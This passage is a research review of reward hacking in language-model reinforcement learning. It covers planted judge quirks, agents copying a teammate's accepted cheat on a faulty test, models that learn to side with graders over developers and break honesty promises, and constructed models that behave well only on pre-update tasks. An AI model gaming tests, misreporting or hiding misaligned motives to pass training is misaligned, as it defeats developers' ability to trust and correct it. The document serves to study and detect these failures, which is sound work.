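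Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the biases themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × quirk,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge and the quirk is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words or phrases, a warm closing, praise for the answer itself and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each quirk on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions (VerInstruct) and the other about health questions (HealthBench).

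They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the proxy reward had pulled away from the clean score and the quirk had become common among high-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result. Six of the eight runs showed hacking:

| Tasks | Quirk | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
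| HealthBench | Particular phrases | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the quirk tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

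odds ratio = (odds of the quirk in good answers) / (odds of the quirk in other answers).

If 20 of 100 good answers and 10 of 100 other answers have a warm closing, the odds of a warm closing are 20/80 = 0.25 and 10/90 ≈ 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the quirk is unrelated to the quality of the answer.

Wang and colleagues found that quirks with lower odds ratios generally took longer to become common. They suggest that when a quirk often accompanies good work, training that rewards good work also makes the quirk more common. If the quirk mostly accompanies poor work, the pressure toward good work conflicts with the pressure toward the quirk. The Price equation describes the same process.

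The idea is plausible, but these six runs are weak evidence for it. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and shuffling six values at random gives a negative correlation at least that strong about 3 percent of the time. Much of the pattern comes from the two self-praise runs, and without them the correlation weakens to −0.4. The quirk with the highest odds ratio did not have the earliest onset. Only two ratios exceed 1, and only slightly, so good work can't have done much to spread most of these quirks, and the bonus must account for most of their spread.

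Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus for two of the quirks and concluded that the relationship held, but their figures for these two contradict it. With a bonus of 0.3, the phrases on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the three-part format on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet their onset came much earlier, at step 133 rather than 316. With a bonus of 1.0, the onsets also came in the opposite order to the one the relationship predicts.

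No hacking appeared in the two remaining runs, which tested a warm closing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available, since few people end a reply to a formatting instruction with good wishes. But an odds ratio doesn't measure rarity. If a quirk appears in 1 in 10,000 good answers and 1 in 10,000 others, the ratio is 1, but the model will still rarely produce it. A fairer test would measure both how often each quirk appeared at the start and which answers it appeared in, over many more than six runs.

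### Easy to find, hard to perform

CHERRL also separates how soon a model discovers a quirk from how quickly it exploits the quirk afterwards. In five of the six runs, the quirk spread rapidly once hacking began. On HealthBench, for example, the rewarded phrases went from 20 to 60 percent of high-scoring answers in 18 steps. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent.

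The likely reason is that the format was harder to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time, the warm closing 99 percent of the time and self-praise 95 percent, but the three-part format only 66 percent. A model that tries a format and gets it wrong a third of the time misses the bonus on those attempts.

A larger bonus helped the agent discover a cheat more than it helped the agent carry it out. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for the HealthBench phrases from step 133 to step 70, but the format's climb from 20 to 30 percent still took about 140 steps. The starting model can therefore delay cheating by rarely trying the cheat or by doing it badly. A developer who watches only for the first cheat can't tell how quickly more will follow.

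### Learning to cheat from a teammate

An agent's exploration prior can change without training. For example, a new instruction made the robot arm push the microwave door. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how other agents' work changes what language models try while their weights stay fixed.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

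Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread without approval. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record cheated.

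Vaid offers two explanations, which probably both apply. The record shows the agent a method that works, and the "accepted" label suggests that the method is allowed. Results from agents with no example to copy support the second explanation. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

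The effect lasted mainly within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that played a series of text games and remembered the earlier ones. Three models often needed several games to discover a cheat, but were much more likely to use it again after the first time. Two other models never cheated in that setup.

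A prior that comes from context disappears when the context does, but it could become permanent if developers train on the resulting outputs. Accepted cheats pass the tests, just as o4-mini's did, so a filter based on test results would let them into the next model's training examples. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour, but the Countdown-Code results suggest that even a small share of such examples could be enough to cause it.

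Models also differed in whether they reported the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, did so in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Do capable models need any preparation?

In most of these experiments, the model received examples, knowledge or a hint before it cheated. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that capable models game their tasks without any of these. They made text versions of a well-known set of small grid worlds designed in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents. Each world has a visible score, and those with a flawed reward also have a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

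The first experiments tested four language models that had not been trained on the tasks. In one world, a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged about 28 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one.

This is weaker evidence of cheating than it appears, because the prompts gave the models the grid and the available moves but not the goal, the rewards or the safety rules. Crossing a tile without being told it is forbidden is a different kind of failure from rewriting a test. In another environment, based on a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same arrow instead of going round the track. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but it looks more like bad play than a successful cheat, because GPT-5-mini's visible score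 was only 9, while a Qwen3 model that completed its laps scored 24. When the researchers told a different Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so not knowing the task accounted for much of its failure.

Their training experiments are more convincing. They applied GRPO to four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had shown a gap between visible and hidden scores before training. In the boat race, the 7B and 14B models learned, without being shown a cheat, to go back and forth over one arrow, which brought the visible score to about 22 and left the hidden score near 0. The models headed for the nearest reward, received reward for doing so, and never sampled a full lap that could have competed with this strategy.

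Several attempts to widen the search made little difference. Prompting the model to question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in the supervisor world but didn't prevent it. Letting the model see more of its own history didn't prevent it either. A small entropy bonus had no visible effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the models' output incoherent.

These results show that a model can learn to cheat without having seen cheating first. They also fit the view that the starting model matters, because here its ordinary habits led straight to the exploit. Going back and forth takes two normal moves, whereas disabling the test in Countdown-Code requires editing a file that the task gives no legitimate reason to touch. Prior exposure to cheating matters most for exploits that a model would be unlikely to try otherwise.

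More capable models can carry out more cheats. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models on eight tasks with a way to score well dishonestly, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. Every model cheated in most of the tasks. The paper also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the trained model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before this training.

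A developer who now begins reinforcement learning from such a model also starts with the habits its earlier training left. Vaid measured a cheating rate of 7 percent for gpt-5.6-luna working alone. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one cheat about 69 percent of the time, so the model would have little trouble discovering how to cheat. Even a model that doesn't cheat in 84 attempts could have a true rate of about 3.5 percent, in which case 43 percent of groups would contain a cheat for training to reinforce.

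## If two motives earn the same reward, which one is learned?

A stricter checker could catch cheats that leave evidence, such as a rewritten test file, and withhold the reward. But it may have no way to distinguish two agents that do the same thing for different reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and the agent learned to run right instead.

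Researchers often describe such differences in terms of motives. A motive here is an internal pattern that affects behaviour across many situations, and it need not involve feelings or conscious intentions. Examples include a habit of working out what the user wants and a habit of working out what the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) will reward. If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, both habits lead to the same answers and so the same reward. A model's written reasoning may hint at which habit it has, but most graders score only the result, and a model can follow a habit without writing about it.

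### The two-motive model

Geodesic adds motives to its simple model of an agent that chooses among strategies. The agent first draws one of three motives at random, and that motive determines how likely each action is. The agent usually fails at the task with the ineffective motive and usually succeeds with the aligned or misaligned one. Outside training, the agent acts as before with the aligned motive but stops doing the task with the misaligned one.

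A motive's average reward in training is

reward of motive m = sum over actions of P(action given m) × reward of the action.

Each action in training is as likely under the aligned motive as under the misaligned one, so this sum is the same for both. The motives therefore follow the same growth equation as tied strategies, and whichever is more common at the start keeps extending its lead.

As an invented example, suppose that the ineffective motive succeeds in 10 percent of attempts everywhere. The other two succeed in 90 percent of attempts in training, but the misaligned one falls to 10 percent outside it. Training continues until the ineffective motive's share has fallen from 80 percent to 1 percent:

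| | Aligned motive starts ahead | Misaligned motive starts ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned / misaligned share at the start | 12% / 8% | 8% / 12% |
| Aligned / misaligned share at the end | 88.5% / 10.5% | 10.5% / 88.5% |
| Success in training at the end | 89% | 89% |
| Success outside training at the start | 20% | 16% |
| Success outside training at the end | 81% | 18% |

A developer who tracked only the training reward would see two identical curves. Before training, a test on tasks outside training would show a gap of only about 3 percentage points, which training widens to more than 60. Similarly, in Geodesic's own simulations, three runs with different starting mixes learned the training task identically, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside it. When two motives start out equal, chance in the first samples can decide which one is learned, as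 it does for tied strategies.

Exact ties are probably rare. Geodesic suggests that a motive for faking good behaviour might occasionally lead the agent to misbehave in training, so the honest motive would earn slightly more. Suppose the faking motive loses the reward in one of every hundred tasks. An honest motive that starts at 1 percent of the mix would then need about 5,400 units of training to overtake it, 20 times as many as with the reward difference of 0.2 used earlier. Real training may stop long before then.

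A motive can also spread because it happens to accompany good work, as the Price equation implies. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait with no effect on the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common with poor ones.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model with a known mixture of policies to see how reinforcement learning would change the mixture. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and easy multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". A policy named Alice answered correctly under label A and refused to answer under label B, while a policy named Bob did the opposite. Every answer began with the policy's name, so the researchers could tell which policy the model was following.

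The fine-tuning data paired each of 375 questions with all four combinations of policy and label, for a total of 1,500 examples. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Reinforcement learning then used 480 prompts, all with label A. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, whichever name it gave.

The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. On identical questions, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. It could still answer these questions, since under label A it did about as well on them as the original Gemma model. Training on label B instead made the model favour Bob and destroyed its performance under label A.

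Accuracy under label A should roughly double when Alice's share doubles, but it rose by only about half. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to measuring accuracy at temperature 0, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mix. In a preliminary check at temperature 1, accuracy doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern held in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It also held when two kinds of question replaced the two labels, and when the policies differed in reasoning language (English or Chinese) instead of name. In the language version, training on label B didn't completely remove the English policy, so the model still occasionally answered correctly under label A.

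In a larger experiment, the team used six labels and twenty policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. They trained on labels A, D and F, and the one policy that answered under all three became dominant. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent under those labels and fell to zero under the rest.

Another experiment used questions labelled by year. Each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly followed the policy with a 2024 cutoff. Training on 2025 questions moved it to the 2025 cutoff in 81 percent of cases, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 cutoff in 96 percent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The team wanted to illustrate how a deceptive model might survive regular retraining by behaving well only on tasks from before its latest update.

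The yearly experiment includes a tie, unlike the Alice and Bob experiment, where only Alice earns rewards under label A. The policies with 2025 and 2026 cutoffs both answer 2025 questions, so by design they earn the same reward in the first round of reinforcement learning. The 2025 policy had supplied 15 percent of the fine-tuning examples and the 2026 policy 5 percent. The more common 2025 policy took over, as the two-motive model predicts. In all these experiments, training selected a whole policy, including the parts that never affected the reward.

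The failures were also possible because the researchers had built them into the models. No policy in the yearly mixture answered questions from 2027, so changing the mix could not have produced one that did. Training mostly changed how often the model used each policy, which is still informative because it could instead have taught Alice to answer under both labels. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere. An artificial model can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where the mixture comes from pretraining, its contents are unknown and the policies aren't labelled.

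### Why varied training may favour a general habit

Motives can also differ in how many tasks they apply to. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a toy model to study when this difference would favour reward-seeking. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across many tasks, habitually reasons about how to achieve reward and acts accordingly. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. At the extreme, it could memorize a good action for every training task.

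On each type of task, the model's expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the probability that a rollout involves reasoning about reward, s is the average reward when it does, and l is the average reward when it doesn't. The post calls l the local skill because it comes from habits suited to that type of task. Both skills improve with practice, and each gets practice only in the rollouts that use it.

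With one type of task, reward-seeking can win by earning more at the start and becoming dominant before the local skill catches up, or by earning the same at first and improving faster. But if reward-seeking is very rare at first, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and usually catches up in time.

Training on more types of task favors reward-seeking if it carries over between them and local skills don't. A model that learns to think about the grader in a coding task may do so in a mathematics task too, whereas a trick for one programming library is useless there. Each new type of task then strengthens the same general habit, while each local skill has to develop separately.

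A simplified version with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.2 more than the local skills, and its advantage disappears after 1,000 units of training. Suppose also that every increase in reward-seeking carries over fully to all other types of task. The growth equation then gives the time it needs to reach half of all rollouts:

| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Time with one type of task | Types of task needed to get there within 1,000 units |
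|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 270 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 26 |
| 1 in a million | 2.5 million | about 2,500 |

Once the habit is rare, making it ten times rarer means it needs about ten times as many types of task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a fuller model in which skills improve gradually, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The pattern also held in simulations with up to 10,000 types of task that differed in their starting skills and in how similar they were. In these simulations, reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skills did.

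In the simplified version, the effect persists even with a fixed training budget. If the same number of rollouts is spread over 26 types of task, each local skill improves 26 times more slowly, while the general habit still benefits from all the rollouts. But the table assumes perfect averages, so it leaves out the difficulty of discovering a very rare habit.

The weakest part of this argument is the division into reward-seeking and local skills. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of a habit of working out what the user wants. If that habit is equally general and earns the same reward, varied training favours both, and the starting mix matters again. Another reader argued that reasoning about reward uses resources, so a model might learn to do without it if it adds nothing to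 the skills the model already has. But the post also assumes that getting better at a local skill never makes reward-seeking more effective, an assumption it calls probably unrealistic. If local skills did help reward-seeking, but not the reverse, reward-seeking would be more likely to win.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that training may favour widely applicable patterns because it reinforces them in more circumstances. It adds a reason why training might favour plain reward-seeking over scheming. A schemer here seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal, so it needs extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward is still the best plan. If the answer in training is always yes, that reasoning is unnecessary there and may fade away. Like the small reward difference in Geodesic's example, this difference in reasoning could separate two motives that otherwise look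 the same.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning setups. They aim to replace verbal arguments about these pressures with measurements, so that developers can identify which ones spread misaligned traits and address the cause.

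### Does a model follow its grader or its developers?

Researchers can distinguish the two motives only in a situation where the motives lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such situations by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Telling the model in the prompt might not have worked, because it could have recognised a test or disbelieved the claim.

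The documents described a conflict. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, and a second set reverses the two preferences. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set and compared how often the copies used the first style. If the grader is G, the other party is D and the style is f, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when G prefers f and D does not) − (rate of f when D prefers f and G does not).

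A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to describe both parties' preferences because a model that aims to please users might otherwise infer that users share the grader's preference. Models made this kind of inference in an earlier version that described only one party's preference, and the method couldn't identify whom they had learned to please. To test the two-party version, researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for each copy on a set of short Python tasks.

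They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
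|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Compared with documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, documents saying that it rewarded completing the task raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold in the earlier version and about 68-fold in the later one. The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

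Across 14 coding tests, the model's average tendency to side with the grader on questions of style also rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied by test. The documents the model had read had less effect on conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, and that effect changed comparatively little during training. This is good evidence that training increased the model's sensitivity to the grader in particular, not just its ability to apply what it had read.

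Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to game tests shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

We can't tell from these results where the habit came from, because Højmark and colleagues didn't vary how often o3 reasoned about graders at the start or how diverse its training tasks were. The rise is consistent with *Physics of RL* but doesn't test its predictions. Their measure also doesn't separate a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. They measured only coding and closely related tasks, so the same model might behave differently in conversation.

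The effect may also depend on the model or how it was trained. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear. This was a small course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

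### Should developers pay more attention to motives than to actions?

In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), Riché and colleagues distinguish an agent's exploration of actions from its exploration of reasons for acting and ways of understanding what it is doing. They argue that safety research should address both but give particular attention to motives.

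In a simulated negotiation, honest cooperation, flattery and subtle pressure might all close the same deal on similar terms, so reward alone doesn't determine which of them the agent learns. Each of those actions could also come from several motives. An agent might cooperate because it wants a fair deal, or because it expects the other side to check its claims. The reward therefore constrains motives even less than it constrains actions.

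Riché and colleagues see this as an opportunity as well as a danger. If developers try to stop an agent from taking a highly rewarded action, training keeps pushing the agent back toward it. If they change only the motive behind the action, the agent can earn as much reward as before, so training is less likely to undo the change. In the two-motive model, moving probability from the misaligned motive to the aligned one doesn't reduce reward, and if the aligned motive becomes the more likely of the two, further training strengthens it.

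They also expect developers to neglect motives. Better exploration of actions makes models more capable, so companies will work on it anyway. Companies have some commercial reason to keep a model's character stable, but a stable character isn't necessarily a good one.

The argument matters most when training rewards something harmful. This can happen because a developer overlooks a loophole, because power is useful to an agent even in harmless tasks, or because someone deliberately trains a ruthless agent. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, described earlier, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Riché and colleagues ask whether developers could keep an agent that learns to exploit a flawed task from also acquiring worse motives.

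Some evidence suggests that motives could affect what a model learns. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can become broadly misaligned, but this largely disappears when the training examples present the code as educational. Prompts used during training can change how a model behaves elsewhere, even when its behaviour in training stays the same. Training on correct results can also increase cheating if much of the written reasoning behind them is about exploits. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that none of these results separates the effect of motives from that of actions.

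They also raise the possibility that a model could learn to describe itself as well-meaning while something else drives its behaviour, much as people rationalize. Changing what a model writes about its motives may therefore leave the motives unchanged. How a model understands its own actions may also have little influence on what it does in new situations. They add that very long reinforcement learning might create forms of goal-directed behaviour that don't depend on the characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, similarly urges humility about how well anyone can currently predict how interventions affect motives.

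Their claim that changing a motive meets little resistance also depends on the two motives earning nearly the same reward. If the worse motive earns even slightly more, for example because it makes the agent quicker to notice loopholes, training will push against the change.

### Is "motive" just another word for behaviour?

One objection is that motives are only a human interpretation of patterns in a model's actions, so talk of exploring motives adds nothing to talk of exploring actions. Riché and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that training affects something between the situation and the action, and that this affects how the model behaves in new situations, whether or not "motive" is the best name for it.

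Part of the argument holds even if the objection is right. A complete policy covers every situation, including those that never occur in training. The policies with 2025 and 2026 cutoffs earn the same reward on 2025 questions, but they are different policies because they act differently on 2026 questions. We can establish this difference without looking inside the network.

Calling something a motive makes the stronger claim that one internal pattern links behaviour in many situations, so that changing the behaviour in one situation changes it in others. Researchers can test this. When Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader, their measurements for three unrelated features of coding style tended to agree, as they should if all three reflected a general tendency to follow the grader.

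Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from harder ones. When the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so that representation was a cause of the behaviour. Showing that a model has a motive as broad as wanting to help people would require similar evidence from many unrelated situations.

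## Does more exploration make unsafe strategies more likely?

Limiting what an agent tries can keep it from learning a harmful strategy, because it can't learn a strategy it never tries, but it can also keep it from finding a good one and leave it with a bad one. More exploration can mean more attempts, or the same number of attempts spread over more kinds of behaviour. Whether either makes an agent less safe depends on which strategies it would otherwise have missed, how much reward they earn, and whether it can recover from a bad try.

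### Wider search finds more loopholes

Suppose a flawed task has five loopholes, and the agent's chances of trying them in any one attempt are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on down to 1 in 10 million. In 10,000 attempts, the agent finds 1.7 of them on average, and in a million attempts it finds 3.7. Training can then reinforce any that yield more reward than doing the task as intended. A search that favors variety can keep even a loophole that yields less reward, as it did with the robot that walked on its elbows.

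Early experiments on this question varied how capable the agents were. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic. They varied capability by changing network size, training length, and the precision of the agent's actions and observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

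In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car merging onto a highway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, because merging slows down the more numerous cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time, since the stopped car never arrived. Longer training and finer actions widen an agent's search, but a larger network may just be better at carrying out a strategy that a smaller one had tried. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence that more exploration makes unsafe strategies more likely.

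Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, they took real regulations with known loopholes and removed the amendments that had closed them. A language model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to score well, and a second model simulated the results. The instructions never asked for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the researchers added a rule against it, so the model had to find a different strategy. Plans that beat the best score so far earned extra reward.

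Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that made the same number of attempts without changing the model's weights:

| Method | Historical loopholes found | Strategies that matched a historical loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| One large batch of attempts | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Prompts that evolve by mutation and crossover | 53.44% | 78.73% |
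| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81% | 79.32% |

In an airline-ticket task, one plan combined several tricks, such as buying a cheap ticket through the traveller's real destination and skipping the last flight. The traveller would take only carry-on luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final stop. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments for that task. Four other models trained the same way found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes.

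The second row of the table shows that the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes when given enough attempts, so most of what training found was already within reach of the model's exploration prior. Reinforcement learning also had no clear advantage on the other 40 environments, which contained planted loopholes. It found about 52 percent of the loopholes in both the realistic and the fictional versions, while the best alternative found 52 and 61 percent, respectively.

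Liu and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature during training in three environments. The model found 57 percent of the loopholes at a temperature of 0.3, 70 percent at 1.0 and 80 percent at 1.5. We would expect this pattern if wider search finds more loopholes, but the results were noisy. For the rules on share trading by company insiders, the model found 60 percent at 0.5 and 30 percent at 0.7. An entropy bonus had no consistent effect. Even at 0.3, the model found more than half of the loopholes, so narrowing the search did little to make these rules safe.

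### When the cheat is the nearest strategy

Sometimes an agent settles on a poor strategy because it hasn't explored enough to find a better one. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to rewrite a user's question so that a search engine would return better documents. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

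In reproductions of earlier methods, the models tended to settle on copying the question word for word. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original question scored 0.663, while rewrites by the untrained Qwen3-4B model averaged 0.637. A model that experiments therefore scores lower at first than one that copies, so training pushes it towards copying before it learns to rewrite well.

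Wang and colleagues forced the model to explore by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever its output was identical to the question. They also changed the prompt, because an earlier version included an instruction to leave the question alone if the model couldn't improve it. If the penalty were 0.1, copying the question would earn a reward of 0.563. The untrained model's average rewrite earns more than that, so the model would have a reason to experiment from the start.

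The resulting models scored between 0.689 and 0.696 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.668 for an earlier reinforcement learning method applied to the same model. Wang and colleagues also gave their models five expert-written strategies for rewriting, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forced exploration. They call the copying reward hacking, but it is a mild case, since the search engine returns fairly good results for the original question.

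The example still shows how an agent can get stuck. Copying was close to what the model already did, and the better strategy lay beyond worse ones. The language models that went back and forth over one arrow in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race were stuck in a similar way, because they never sampled a full lap, and modest attempts to widen the search didn't help. Extra exploration can help a stuck agent only if the agent reaches the better strategy and earns a higher reward for it.

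### Unfound flaws stay in the reward

Keeping an agent from finding a loophole also leaves the loophole in place. In CHERRL, the agent never learned to exploit two of the quirks planted in the judge, but the judge would still have rewarded it for doing so in a longer run. Suppose a cheat has a one-in-100-million chance of appearing in each attempt. A pilot run with a million attempts has a 1 percent chance of finding it. A later run with a billion attempts has a 99.995 percent chance, and by then the model may be more capable and the cheat more harmful.

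A narrow search in the pilot run can therefore give a developer false confidence in the reward. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes what can happen when flaws remain in a large run. The company trained a model on many of its production tasks that were open to reward hacking, to simulate a training run without its usual efforts to prevent and detect it. The model learned to cheat and later misbehaved in more serious ways.

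By the same reasoning, exploration can also be protective. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could run a search like theirs on a proposed rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking any gaps it finds. The search would still produce unsafe strategies, but in a simulation, so people could fix the rule before anyone used those strategies.

### Which strategy is closer, and which pays more

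The cases for "yes" and "no" fit together once we ask which strategy the agent is likely to find first and which one the proxy reward favours:

| | Cheating pays more | Honest work pays more |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheating is easier to find** | The agent probably cheats, with or without more exploration | More exploration can help the agent stop cheating |
| **Honest work is easier to find** | More exploration can lead the agent to cheat | The agent probably works honestly, with or without more exploration |

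Pan and colleagues' traffic task belongs in the bottom left cell, and SAGE belongs in the top right if we count copying as the cheat. The same change to exploration has opposite effects in these two cells.

The growth equation from earlier shows how closeness and reward combine. Suppose an agent uses only two strategies, and the rarer one pays more. If its starting probability p is small, the time it needs to become as common as the other is roughly

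time ≈ 1 / (2 × p × reward gap).

With the reward gap of 0.2 used earlier, if broader exploration raises a cheat's starting probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the time it needs to take over falls from about 25,000 units of training to about 2,500. In a run of 10,000 units, cheating would then take over only with the broader exploration. The same times apply to honest work replacing cheating, if honest work starts out equally rare and earns 0.2 more reward.

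Halving the reward gap doubles the time, so a small gap gives a developer longer to notice a problem. The formula assumes average updates and leaves out failures and chance. It also assumes that exploration changes only p, but a higher temperature can ruin a strategy's later steps too.

### When mistakes can't be undone

In the cases so far, a bad attempt has lost the agent only a little reward. Two theoretical results describe what can happen when a single mistake could be permanent, or when the agent believes it could be.

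*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, updates those probabilities as it observes the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Even with so few restrictions on what it can learn, AIXI is not guaranteed to discover the best strategy.

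The proof constructs a prior that prevents this. The prior can be built around any fixed policy that a program could carry out, such as always pressing the left button. It gives most of its weight to a world in which any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, everything it sees fits that world, so it never gets evidence against the prior's prediction. The agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than a certain amount of reward from doing so, and that amount can be as small as we like.

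A simpler example shows that the belief needn't be extreme. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and a reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much, so pressing left forever is worth 5. The agent thinks there is a 51 percent chance that pressing the right button brings zero reward forever, and a 49 percent chance that it brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. Pressing right is then worth 0.49 × 10 = 4.9, so the agent never tries it. If the right button would in fact have given 1 at every step, the agent misses half the reward it could have received.

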